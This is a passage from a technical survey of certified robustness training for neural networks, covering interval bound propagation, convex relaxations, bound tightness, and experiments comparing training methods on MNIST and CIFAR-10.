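Based on these one-dimensional results, Baader and colleagues hypothesise that tighter relaxations give training a "larger effective hypothesis space". If they are right, better networks exist, but finding them requires solving the harder optimisation problem that tighter relaxations create. Theorems support the hypothesis, but training runs do not yet. The theorems also allow a network of any finite size, whereas the hypothesis concerns one fixed architecture.

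### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as the maximum. A network can compute it with one ReLU, as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). On the box [0, 1]², x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. Because the function never decreases in either input, evaluating it at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would give the exact range.

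Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids this problem on all boxes. They suppose that a precise network exists and derive a contradiction in four steps:

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions, on each of which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal. Shifting and rescaling the inputs turns this neighbourhood into one that covers [−1, 1]².
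2. ReLUs that never switch there are linear, so they can be merged into the affine parts of the network. All remaining ReLUs switch where z = x − y is zero.
3. A weighted sum of such ReLUs equals γz + α ReLU(z) for some γ and α, and so does a ReLU applied to an expression of this form. Replacing the original with the simpler expression never loosens the triangle bounds. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the whole network to a linear function plus a single term α ReLU(x − y).
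4. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound on [0, 1]² is 1.5. The original network had bounds at least as loose, so it was not precise.

The theorem also covers IBP and DeepPoly, which are looser than the triangle relaxation. It rules out precise networks for the class of convex, monotone, piecewise-linear functions as a whole, but not for every member. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) belongs to this class, and the one-ReLU network that computes it has exact IBP bounds on every box.

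The size of the error depends on the box. If both inputs range over the same interval of length s, the triangle bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2, and the IBP bound by s. For perturbations of ±8/255, s is 16/255, so the errors are about 0.031 and 0.063. These errors matter only if they exceed the margin by which the correct class wins, though they can accumulate when a network takes many maxima in a row.

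### A barrier for every convex relaxation

In the 2026 version of their study of multi-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues prove that no fixed convex relaxation is exact for all networks, however many neurons it treats jointly. They have formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Their argument starts with the tightest relaxation that works layer by layer. A small network from the proof shows how it fails. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first hidden layer compute u₁ = x + 1 and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

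|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|

This is never below 1/2 on the bent path, but it is zero at (1, 1/2), the midpoint between the path's two ends. Any convex set that contains both ends also contains this midpoint. A layerwise relaxation passes a convex set to the next layer, and later layers cannot remove the extra point. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, and multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error as large as one likes.

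A relaxation might avoid this by treating several consecutive layers together. Mao and colleagues allow it to cover any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. They then insert identity layers between the two parts of the network until no jointly treated group spans both, so the bad example still works. Only a relaxation of the entire network at once is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. The result also holds for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, so they call it a universal convex barrier.

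On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues take the barrier as a reason not to sacrifice more speed for greater precision than current methods offer. That goes further than the theorem, which starts with a relaxation and then constructs a network for which it gives poor bounds. Certified training instead looks for weights that suit a given relaxation, so the effective hypothesis class depends more on which functions have at least one network with good bounds.

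### Clipping the output

On that question, Mao and colleagues have a positive result. For every piecewise-linear function f and every bounded convex region with flat faces, such as a box, some network computes f on the region and has exact bounds there under the tightest layerwise relaxation. Let m and n be the minimum and maximum of f on the region. Their construction takes any network for f and clips its output to [m, n] with two extra ReLUs:

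g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − n)

On the region, f already lies between m and n, so clipping changes nothing and g = f. Although the bounds that reach the last layers may be far too wide, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m for every value of f. This inequality is linear, so it also holds throughout the convex hull that the joint relaxation computes. The output bounds are therefore exactly m and n.

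This construction is circular as a way of certifying networks, because building g requires m and n, the numbers that a verifier is supposed to find. Finding them is NP-hard in general. Mao and colleagues also warn that the relaxation itself may be intractable to compute for the new network. They value the construction because it implies that multi-neuron relaxations do not restrict which piecewise-linear functions a network can represent with exact bounds.

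The poster sketches a different construction, which copies the input into every layer so that it is still available at the last layer. The bent-path example shows that this does not work. In that example, u₁ = x + 1 is already a copy of the input, yet the false point (1, 1/2) remains, even if u₁ is carried forward to the last layer.

### One box against every box

The impossibility theorem for the maximum and the result of Mao and colleagues concern different tasks. Baader and colleagues require one network with exact bounds on every box, while the clipping construction starts from a fixed region and may use a different network for each region. Mao and colleagues nevertheless contrast the two results and conclude that multi-neuron relaxations can do what single-neuron relaxations cannot.

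The maximum on [0, 1]² makes it possible to give IBP the easier task too. For h = y + ReLU(x − y), IBP returns [0, 2]. With m = 0 and n = 1, the construction of Mao and colleagues becomes ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1), for which IBP returns [−1, 2]. Clipping with side-by-side ReLUs has made the bounds worse. The two-ReLU step does the same clipping in sequence:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(h))

IBP now gives exact bounds: [0, 2] for the inner ReLU, [−1, 1] after the subtraction, [0, 1] for the outer ReLU and [0, 1] for the output. In general, n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(f − m)) has exact IBP bounds on any one box, for every f. The triangle relaxation is exact on [0, 1]² even for the side-by-side version, because it keeps the relation between each ReLU and h.

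A network that computes the maximum can therefore have exact bounds under a single-neuron relaxation on [0, 1]² itself, but not on every box inside it. On the smaller box [0.4, 0.6]², the sequential clip at 0 and 1 has no effect, so IBP returns [0.4, 0.8], although the true range is [0.4, 0.6].

The claimed separation thus depends on requiring exact bounds on every box, and a version of it holds under that requirement. Mao and colleagues show that a weak multi-neuron relaxation, which bounds one ReLU jointly with all the inputs to its layer, is exact for y + ReLU(x − y) on [0, 1]². The relaxation includes the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. The same argument works on every smaller box, because if x ≤ u and y ≤ v, then y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ max(u, v) is a linear inequality in y and the ReLU's output, so the joint relaxation includes it. The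 lower bound is also exact, because the ReLU is at least 0 and at least x − y. This network therefore has exact bounds on every box in the square, which no network for the maximum can have under the triangle relaxation. Neither paper proves that every piecewise-linear function of several inputs has such a network.

### The boxes that training uses

Certified training matches neither condition. Its loss depends only on the boxes for the training examples, one per example, and a single network must handle them all. Its bounds need not be exact, as long as they prove that the correct class scores highest throughout each box.

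If the network may be as large as necessary, IBP can meet even the demand for exact bounds on any finite number of boxes that do not touch. The clip only needs limits that vary with the input. Let U be a function that equals the maximum of f over each box everywhere on that box, and let L do the same for the minimum. Between the boxes, U rises and L falls steeply enough for f to stay between them. The network

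U − ReLU(U − L − ReLU(f − L))

then computes f everywhere in a bounded input range. The bumps that separated the training images in the discussion of interval bounds can supply U and L, with no interval error on any of the boxes. On each box, IBP treats U and L as constants, so the clip works as it did for a single box. The network again needs hundreds of millions of ReLUs for CIFAR-10.

For finitely many separate boxes, tighter bounds add no functions when network size is unlimited. Any advantage must come from the limited size and depth of the architecture. For example, IBP cannot certify the signs within 0.5 of all nine points with alternating labels for any one-hidden-layer network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 at those points.

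Under the triangle relaxation or DeepPoly, 16 ReLUs in one hidden layer are enough to certify the same labels. The function can be constant within 0.5 of each point and linear across each of the eight gaps, with two kinks per gap. No ReLU switches inside any of the nine regions, and both relaxations treat affine layers and unswitched ReLUs exactly, so their bounds are exactly +1 or −1. If every ReLU opens to the right, all 16 are on at the last point, each with a weight of 2 or −2. IBP adds the radii of their weighted outputs and returns an interval that extends 16 on either side of the true output. The bump construction used a second hidden layer and 27 ReLUs to certify these labels with IBP.

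For one hidden layer, a tighter relaxation therefore enlarges the class of functions that can be certified on a finite set of boxes, as the hypothesis of Baader and colleagues predicts. The example has a single input, and these theorems give no estimate of how much a convolutional image network would gain.

Part of the gain may also disappear when a branch-and-bound verifier checks the trained network, since splitting into cases can make up for a loose relaxation. A tighter relaxation then mainly saves time. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more subproblems with the tightest layerwise relaxation than with a single-neuron one. For the maximum of d inputs, computed two at a time, it needs one subproblem with the multi-neuron relaxation and 2^(d−1) with single-neuron relaxations such as DeepPoly, or 512 for ten inputs. If the verifier splits only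 the input box and uses IBP on the parts, it never gets the exact maximum of even two numbers, because the part that contains the corner (1, 1) always has an upper bound above 1. Under a time limit, these differences can affect which networks are certified, even though the verifier could eventually settle every case.

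## What interval training does to a network's weights

The theorems about relaxations concern which networks could have good bounds, but don't describe the weights that IBP training produces. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* is the most direct attempt to describe them. Mao and colleagues derive a condition on the weights under which IBP is exact, then measure how close trained networks come to meeting it. They begin with deep linear networks, which apply several weight matrices in a row with no ReLUs in between.

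### The best box and the IBP box

A linear network with two layers computes W₂W₁x. Let ε be the vector of input radii. The whole network is one linear map with the matrix W₂W₁, so the smallest box that contains all its outputs has radius

|W₂W₁| ε

IBP applies its rule for affine layers twice and gets

|W₂| |W₁| ε

Both boxes are centred on the network's output at x. Their sizes differ because terms of opposite sign can cancel if the matrices are multiplied first, but not if the absolute values are taken first.

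For example, let W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1], and let both inputs have radius ε. The hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which add up to 2x₁. The product matrix W₂W₁ is [2, 0], so the smallest valid output radius is 2ε. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of 2ε and their sum a radius of 4ε, because it bounds the neurons separately and the x₂ terms never cancel.

Tightness (τ) is the best radius divided by the IBP radius, which is 0.5 in this example. Doubling all the weights enlarges both boxes by the same factor, so the tightness doesn't change. If the network outputs each wrong logit minus the correct one, we can tell from the best box exactly whether the network is robust. At tightness 1 the IBP box is the best box, so IBP is enough to tell.

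Low tightness raises the IBP loss. An adversary can lower the margin of a linear classifier by up to ε‖w‖₁, where w here comes from the product matrix. IBP subtracts ε‖w‖₁/τ, where τ is the tightness. With ‖w‖₁ = 20 and ε = 2/255, the true worst-case reduction is 0.16. IBP subtracts 0.20 if the tightness is 0.8, but 157 if it is 0.001. Training can reduce this penalty by making the function less sensitive or the bounds tighter.

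### When the two boxes agree

Every path from input j through hidden neuron k to output i contributes the product of its two weights to entry (i, j) of W₂W₁. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output contribute values of opposite sign. They call such a network propagation invariant. In the example, the two paths from x₂ contribute 1 and −1, so the condition fails. Setting both weights on x₂ to zero gives the same function, 2x₁, with tightness 1.

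Networks without negative weights always meet the sign condition, but others can meet it too. The condition still restricts the signs of the entries of W₂W₁. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights to or from the hidden layer, the signs of any three entries determine the sign of the fourth. Four paths run through each hidden neuron, and the product of their contributions contains each of the neuron's four weights twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. Under the sign condition, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as the paths that make it up, so the product of the four entries is also positive.

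In a d × d product matrix, the signs of one row and one column therefore determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free (19 of 100 for d = 10). Any two outputs must respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. With three or more outputs, at least two must respond in the same direction to every input. If the outputs were class scores, every pixel that raised one of these two scores would also raise the other.

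But the assumption about zeros matters a great deal. Any d × d matrix M is the product of W₂ = M and W₁ = I, the identity matrix. Only one path then contributes for each pair of input and output, so the tightness is 1 whatever the signs in M. A linear network with d inputs, d hidden neurons and d outputs can therefore compute every linear function with exact IBP bounds. The theorem excludes most of the dense ways of computing these functions. In the sparse solution, the first layer only copies its input, which fits the earlier suggestion that tight bounds use up capacity.

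The condition extends to deeper linear networks, where it covers every path through all the layers. It becomes stricter with depth because more paths have to agree.

### Tightness before training

Randomly initialised weights are far from meeting the condition. With n hidden neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n random terms that partly cancel, so its typical size grows only as √n. IBP adds up their absolute values, and that sum grows as n. Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the expected radii for Gaussian weights, which for large n is about

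τ ≈ √(π / 2n)

For n = 500, the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the best box. Quadrupling n halves the tightness.

Depth has a stronger effect. For L layers with at least n neurons each, the expected tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers of width 500, it is below 0.0002, and the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. A common initialisation for IBP training rescales the weights to keep the IBP box the same size from layer to layer, but this does not improve tightness, which does not depend on scale.

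For a two-layer ReLU network at initialisation, the tightness is higher by a factor that approaches √2 as the width grows. About half the neurons are off, which has the same effect as halving the width. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

### Why IBP training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for linear networks, the IBP loss favours higher tightness under some assumptions. One is that every entry of the best-box matrix |W₂W₁| is the same fraction τ of the matching entry of the IBP matrix |W₂||W₁|. The example above violates this, since its fractions are 1 and 0. Another is that small changes to the weights have a smaller relative effect on the entries of the best-box matrix than on those of the IBP matrix, by a factor of at most c.

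In the version that Mao and colleagues published in 2024, c = 1/2 was enough. Their proof treated the loss's sensitivity to the box radius as constant while the weights changed. The revised proof, which they have formalised in Lean, drops this simplification and needs stronger assumptions. The inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and c must satisfy

2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c

where M is the largest row sum of the best-box matrix. For M = 10, c can be at most about 0.046, so the entries of the IBP matrix must change at least 22 times as fast, in relative terms, as those of the best-box matrix.

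Under these assumptions, a small gradient step on the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss does not lower the tightness. Training follows the gradient of the whole IBP loss, which includes the ordinary loss, and the theorem does not limit how the ordinary loss affects tightness. The theorem explains why IBP training pushes towards tight bounds but does not predict how tight they become.

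### Narrow layers

Image datasets often have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. Suppose all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. A linear network can compress each input to k numbers and reconstruct it without error, so a hidden layer of width k is enough for the data points themselves.

A hidden layer of width k is enough to reconstruct points in a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, but not the boxes around them, which extend beyond the subspace. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a random subspace and large d, reconstruction enlarges the IBP radius by an average factor of about 0.64k. The tightest box containing the true outputs also grows, by a factor of about 0.8√k. For k = 100, the factors are 64 and 8. If the hidden layer has width d, the network can use the identity matrix and neither box grows. They conclude that networks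 need wide layers for tight bounds even when the data are simple. The result applies to typical subspaces, but not to all of them. If k of the original pixels spanned the subspace, a layer of width k could keep those pixels without enlarging any box.

### Extending the measure to ReLU networks

At a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and it stays that way for small enough perturbations. Mao and colleagues therefore remove the neurons that are off and apply the linear formula to the remaining weights. The resulting local tightness compares how fast the best box and the IBP box grow as ε rises from zero. Computing it takes only matrix products, whereas computing the true tightness at a given ε is intractable.

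Local tightness is exact as long as no ReLU switches within the box. For larger boxes, Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with the true value on small three-layer networks, where mixed-integer programming could still find the best box. On MNIST, with networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was below 0.5% up to that radius and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for an adversarially trained network, while local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained one. The CIFAR-10 test went up to ε = 0.01, which covers the smaller standard radius, 2/255, but not the larger one, 8/255 (about 0.031), although they describe 0.01 as larger than 8/255.

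The measure also fails to detect a kind of looseness central to the impossibility theorems. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), exactly one ReLU is active at any x other than zero, so the local tightness is 1. But on [−1, 1], IBP's range is twice as wide as the true one, so the actual tightness is 0.5.

### Tightness and accuracy after training

Mao and colleagues measured local tightness for a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. The comparison covers adversarial training, IBP, SABR, IBP-R (which adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training) and COLT (which trains without interval bounds). The accuracies of COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, and COLT's certified accuracies differ slightly from those in the SortNet comparison. All accuracies in the table are in per cent.

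| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Natural / certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Natural / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

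At both radii, methods with tighter bounds always have lower natural accuracy, but the drop in accuracy is not proportional to the increase in tightness. At 8/255, COLT's tightness is only 0.05 higher than adversarial training's, but its natural accuracy is 17.6 points lower. From IBP-R to SABR, tightness rises by more than 0.8 and natural accuracy falls by only 3.2 points. SABR and IBP have almost the same tightness but differ by six points in natural accuracy. The methods also differ in how strongly they reduce the function's sensitivity, so the table cannot isolate the effect of tightness.

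A second experiment varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05 for a three-layer network. With IBP and SABR, tightness increased with the radius and reached 0.98, which is close to propagation invariance. Adversarial training hardly changed tightness. At radii up to 0.005, the IBP-based methods had lower natural accuracy, which also reduced their certified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 and above, their tighter bounds gave them higher certified accuracy than adversarial training.

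In these experiments, the radius to be certified and the size of the box that IBP propagates are partly confounded. SABR can separate them because it propagates a box of radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1. Using three values of λ and many values of ε on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on λε. Training for ε = 8/255 with λ = 1/4 should therefore give about the same tightness as plain IBP at 2/255. This fits the margin calculation above, where dividing by τ magnifies the propagated radius. The pattern also held on MNIST, except at very large radii.

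Training with smaller boxes can improve both natural and certified accuracy. For a seven-layer network at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 raised both until λ reached 0.4, where tightness had fallen below 0.5. Much of the tightness that plain IBP produces is therefore unnecessary for certification at this radius, at least when an exact verifier checks the result.

### Why width helps more than depth

Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with IBP at 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well each network fits its objective. This share peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell with depth up to seven layers and then rose, which they read as stronger regularisation.

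After a ReLU, all values are nonnegative, so an extra layer can pass them on unchanged without loosening the IBP bounds. A 13-layer network can therefore copy the best seven-layer one if its added layers are wide enough. This suggests that the decline comes from which networks training reaches, since a smaller certifiable set cannot easily explain it.

Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width raised the certified share of the training set at every step, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and gradually reduced tightness. One possible reason is that extra width lowers the initial tightness much less than extra depth does, so training has less lost tightness to recover.

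Doubling the width mostly produced small gains on test images. At 2/255, it raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP and from 60.87% to 62.03% for IBP-R. At 8/255, the certified accuracy of plain IBP fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues state that width helped in all settings. The effect was much larger for a narrow fully connected network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where increasing the hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and reduced tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

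### How well the sign condition describes the class

The sign condition is an easy test of membership. For a linear network, it only requires multiplying the matrices and comparing the results. For a ReLU network, computing local tightness at each input takes only slightly more computation. Membership in the strict certifiable set is harder to check because it requires the true output range. But the sign condition is exact only for linear networks. For ReLU networks, it describes the behaviour near each input and leaves out the ReLUs switching on or off, which makes IBP loose on larger boxes.

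Robust networks also don't have to come close to meeting it. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 in the table with a tightness of 0.033, so its IBP boxes were about 30 times too wide. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measured tightness for more methods, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the smaller radius on each dataset, the ranking by certified accuracy was exactly the reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, all the certified networks were much tighter, but networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. High tightness is therefore characteristic of training with large interval boxes, not of certified training in general.

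Besides aligning signs, training can tighten the bounds by switching neurons off, because a ReLU that is off throughout the box adds nothing to the IBP radius. Earlier work had found that IBP training switches many neurons off. Mao and colleagues found that more accurate methods do not always keep more of them on. On MNIST, two such methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, left fewer neurons active than IBP did at ε = 0.1 but more at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, no certified training method kept more neurons active. A description of the trained networks would need to cover this pattern of activity as well as the signs, and the theory for linear networks has no counterpart to it.

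Architectures can also meet the sign condition by design. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies networks that read a sequence one step at a time and multiply an internal state by a matrix at each step. For fixed matrices, it derives the same condition across time: interval bounds lose nothing from step to step if the product of the absolute matrices equals the absolute value of their product, wherever the inputs can vary. Diagonal matrices always satisfy this, but rotations generally do not. For the matrix 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], the true state shrinks to about 0.85 times its size at each step when there is no new input, but the interval box grows by a factor of 1.2. Mamba, a widely used sequence model, has diagonal, nonnegative state updates, so its recurrence adds no looseness of its own, even without certified training. Its interval bounds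 can still be very loose because IBP loses precision when it computes the coefficients for each step.

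## Whether the class or the optimisation limits accuracy

The sign condition and the theorems about relaxations concern networks that could exist. On the fourth view, accuracy depends on the reached set, the networks that training returns, because these are far less accurate than the best networks in the certifiable set. The ℓ∞-distance networks were one example, since their training missed a perfect solution within their class. For ordinary ReLU networks, the most striking evidence is that training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks.

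### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 with each of five relaxations, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The relaxations were IBP, CROWN, hBox, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP (R). hBox treats affine layers exactly, but uses the same constant bounds as IBP for a ReLU that may be on or off. DeepZ encloses such a ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

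The precision score in the table measures how much each relaxation can certify on one ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training (%) | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | yes | no |
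| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | no | no |

IBP had the lowest precision and gave the best network. It also led in four of the five other combinations of dataset and architecture.

Like the triangle relaxation, hBox certifies every example that IBP certifies with the same weights, so its best network is at least as good as IBP's. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never do worse than training with IBP on the training examples, so a smaller certifiable set cannot explain its worse results. This argument does not cover CROWN or DeepZ, because their lower bound for a ReLU can be negative where IBP's is zero, so neither is always at least as tight as IBP.

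### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace the paradox to two properties of the loss as a function of the weights. One is discontinuity, which even a single neuron can produce. Let y = 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1.

CROWN uses whichever of two lower bounds for the ReLU leaves the smaller area. For w ≤ 0 it uses ReLU(z) ≥ 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y. For w > 0 it uses ReLU(z) ≥ z, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound on y therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, then rises back to 1 at w = 1. If training follows the gradient to raise this bound from w = 0.01, it increases w, although lowering w by 0.01 would raise the bound from 0.01 to 1.

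hBox has jumps in other places. Let two separate neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and let the output be their difference, which is always zero. As long as both neurons may be off, hBox bounds them independently and gets a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are on for every x, hBox treats them exactly, and the bound leaps to 0. Below the jump, the gradient again favours moving away from it. IBP's bound stays at −2 beyond w = 1, which is looser but continuous. In a large network, every ReLU can cause such jumps.

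The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. If the first-layer weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ, because IBP only adds, scales and clips. DeepZ and CROWN also compute the slope u/(u − l) for every uncertain ReLU with input range [l, u]. This makes the bounds ratios of polynomials in δ, with a degree of up to

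2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

for M neurons per layer, where B is one less than the number of ReLU layers. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the limit is 60,000. Real networks may stay well below it, but curves of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of jumps, sensitivity and tightness, so Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They first loosened IBP by widening the interval before every ReLU by 2 on each side, and certified accuracy on MNIST was 73.4%. They then widened the intervals by smaller amounts that jump as the bounds change, which makes the relaxation tighter than the fixed widening but discontinuous. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%. With 300 times as many jumps it fell to 24.9% on average, and with 1,000 times as many to 11.3%, which is no better than guessing.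 Many jumps can therefore prevent training from working even when the bounds are tighter.

Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter relaxations to remove their jumps or lower their sensitivity. These changes often made the relaxations looser or introduced new jumps, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

### When interval training provably succeeds

Training with IBP's smoother loss provably works under narrow conditions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* for a network with one hidden layer, two classes and the logistic loss. Training changes only the first layer and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. No two training inputs may lie on the same line through the origin, even after perturbation. If the perturbation radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, the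 IBP loss falls exponentially, and with high probability IBP eventually certifies every training example.

The proof relies on a very wide network being able to fit the data while each neuron's weights barely move. Few neurons then switch on or off during training, which keeps the loss falling. But perturbations add a term to the initial loss that grows as ε√m for a layer of width m. Training has to remove this loss while the weights provably stay near their starting values, and the time for which they do so also grows as √m. Extra width therefore doesn't help if ε is too large.

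The largest ε the theorem allows shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³) for n examples with d inputs each. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, this factor is below 10⁻¹⁹, so the theorem covers no radius used in practice.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 5. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, training ended near 50% error, the same as random guessing. These runs used the full radius from the start, whereas practical training raises it gradually, so a better schedule might have avoided some of the failures. The failures also may not be due to the optimiser, because interval bounds are especially restrictive for networks with one hidden layer.

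### Smoothing the loss

If optimisation is the obstacle, tighter relaxations should overtake IBP once the loss is easier to minimise. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

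This average is provably continuous and has derivatives of every order, as long as L does not grow too fast. In the example with one neuron, the drop at w = 0 becomes a slope that leads back up to the higher side. If σ is too small, the noise leaves bad local optima in place, and if it is too large, the noise flattens the good ones.

Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues approximate it in two ways. PGPE compares the loss with random noise added to the weights to the loss with the same noise subtracted. It usually needed 256 loss evaluations per step, but it works even for relaxations without usable gradients. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but these gradients don't reflect the size of a jump, so RGS does not always follow the smoothed loss.

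The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. CNN3 has about 5,000 weights on MNIST and 7,000 on CIFAR-10, and its smoothed results use PGPE. CNN5 has 281,000 weights on CIFAR-10, and its smoothed results use RGS. MN-BaB, the exact verifier, certified all the networks.

| Network, dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
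| CNN3, MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| CNN3, MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12 | – | 25.25 |

Smoothed DeepPoly training overtook IBP at the smaller radii but not at the larger ones. When both were trained with PGPE, DeepPoly beat IBP in all four CNN3 settings. But that comparison favours DeepPoly, because IBP did worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP reached 37.69% with ordinary gradients and 34.09% with PGPE. The PGPE runs also started from an adversarially trained network, so smoothing was not the only change.

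The largest gain was with a network of only about 1,100 weights, on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Smoothing raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for IBP. α-CROWN, a still tighter relaxation, reached 85.15%.

On CNN5 at 2/255, DeepPoly beat IBP by almost eight points without smoothing, and smoothing added less than two more. The paradox therefore doesn't hold in every setting. Jovanović and colleagues trained at large radii and certified each network with its training relaxation, whereas an exact verifier can also certify networks that the training relaxation cannot.

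With smoothed DeepPoly training, a wider CNN5 of 1.25 million weights reached 72.64% natural and 59.34% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Both figures are higher than those of IBP on CNN7, the field's standard network, which has 17.2 million weights. These results support the conjecture that tighter relaxations give a larger effective hypothesis space, at least for small networks and small radii.

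At 8/255, smoothed DeepPoly training gave a certified accuracy of 25.25% from its usual random start and 29.25% from an IBP-trained CNN5. The architecture, relaxation and loss were the same, so the four-point difference can only come from the reached set. Even the better run barely exceeded IBP's 29.12%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides, because many more neurons can switch within the ball and certification becomes harder. If they are right, a better optimiser alone would not be enough at large radii.

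No one has yet tested this on CNN7, the standard network, because training takes too much compute. PGPE took 304 GPU hours to train CNN3 on MNIST. RGS only doubles the compute needed to train with DeepPoly, but DeepPoly itself needs too much for CNN7.

### Losses that mix an attack with interval bounds

The most successful methods keep IBP and combine it with an attack, as SABR does with its small boxes. TAPS splits the network in two. IBP computes a box that contains the outputs of the first part, and an attack searches this box for the worst input to the second part. IBP overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses:

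(1 − α) · loss at the attack's input + α · IBP loss

Even a small α can change which network has the lower loss. Suppose network A has an attack loss of 0.3 and an IBP loss of 5, while network B has losses of 0.6 and 0.65. B has the lower loss under IBP training. With α = 0.01, the mixed MTL-IBP loss is 0.347 for A and 0.6005 for B, so A has the lower loss. If an exact verifier can prove that A is robust, A can be certified despite its loose interval bounds.

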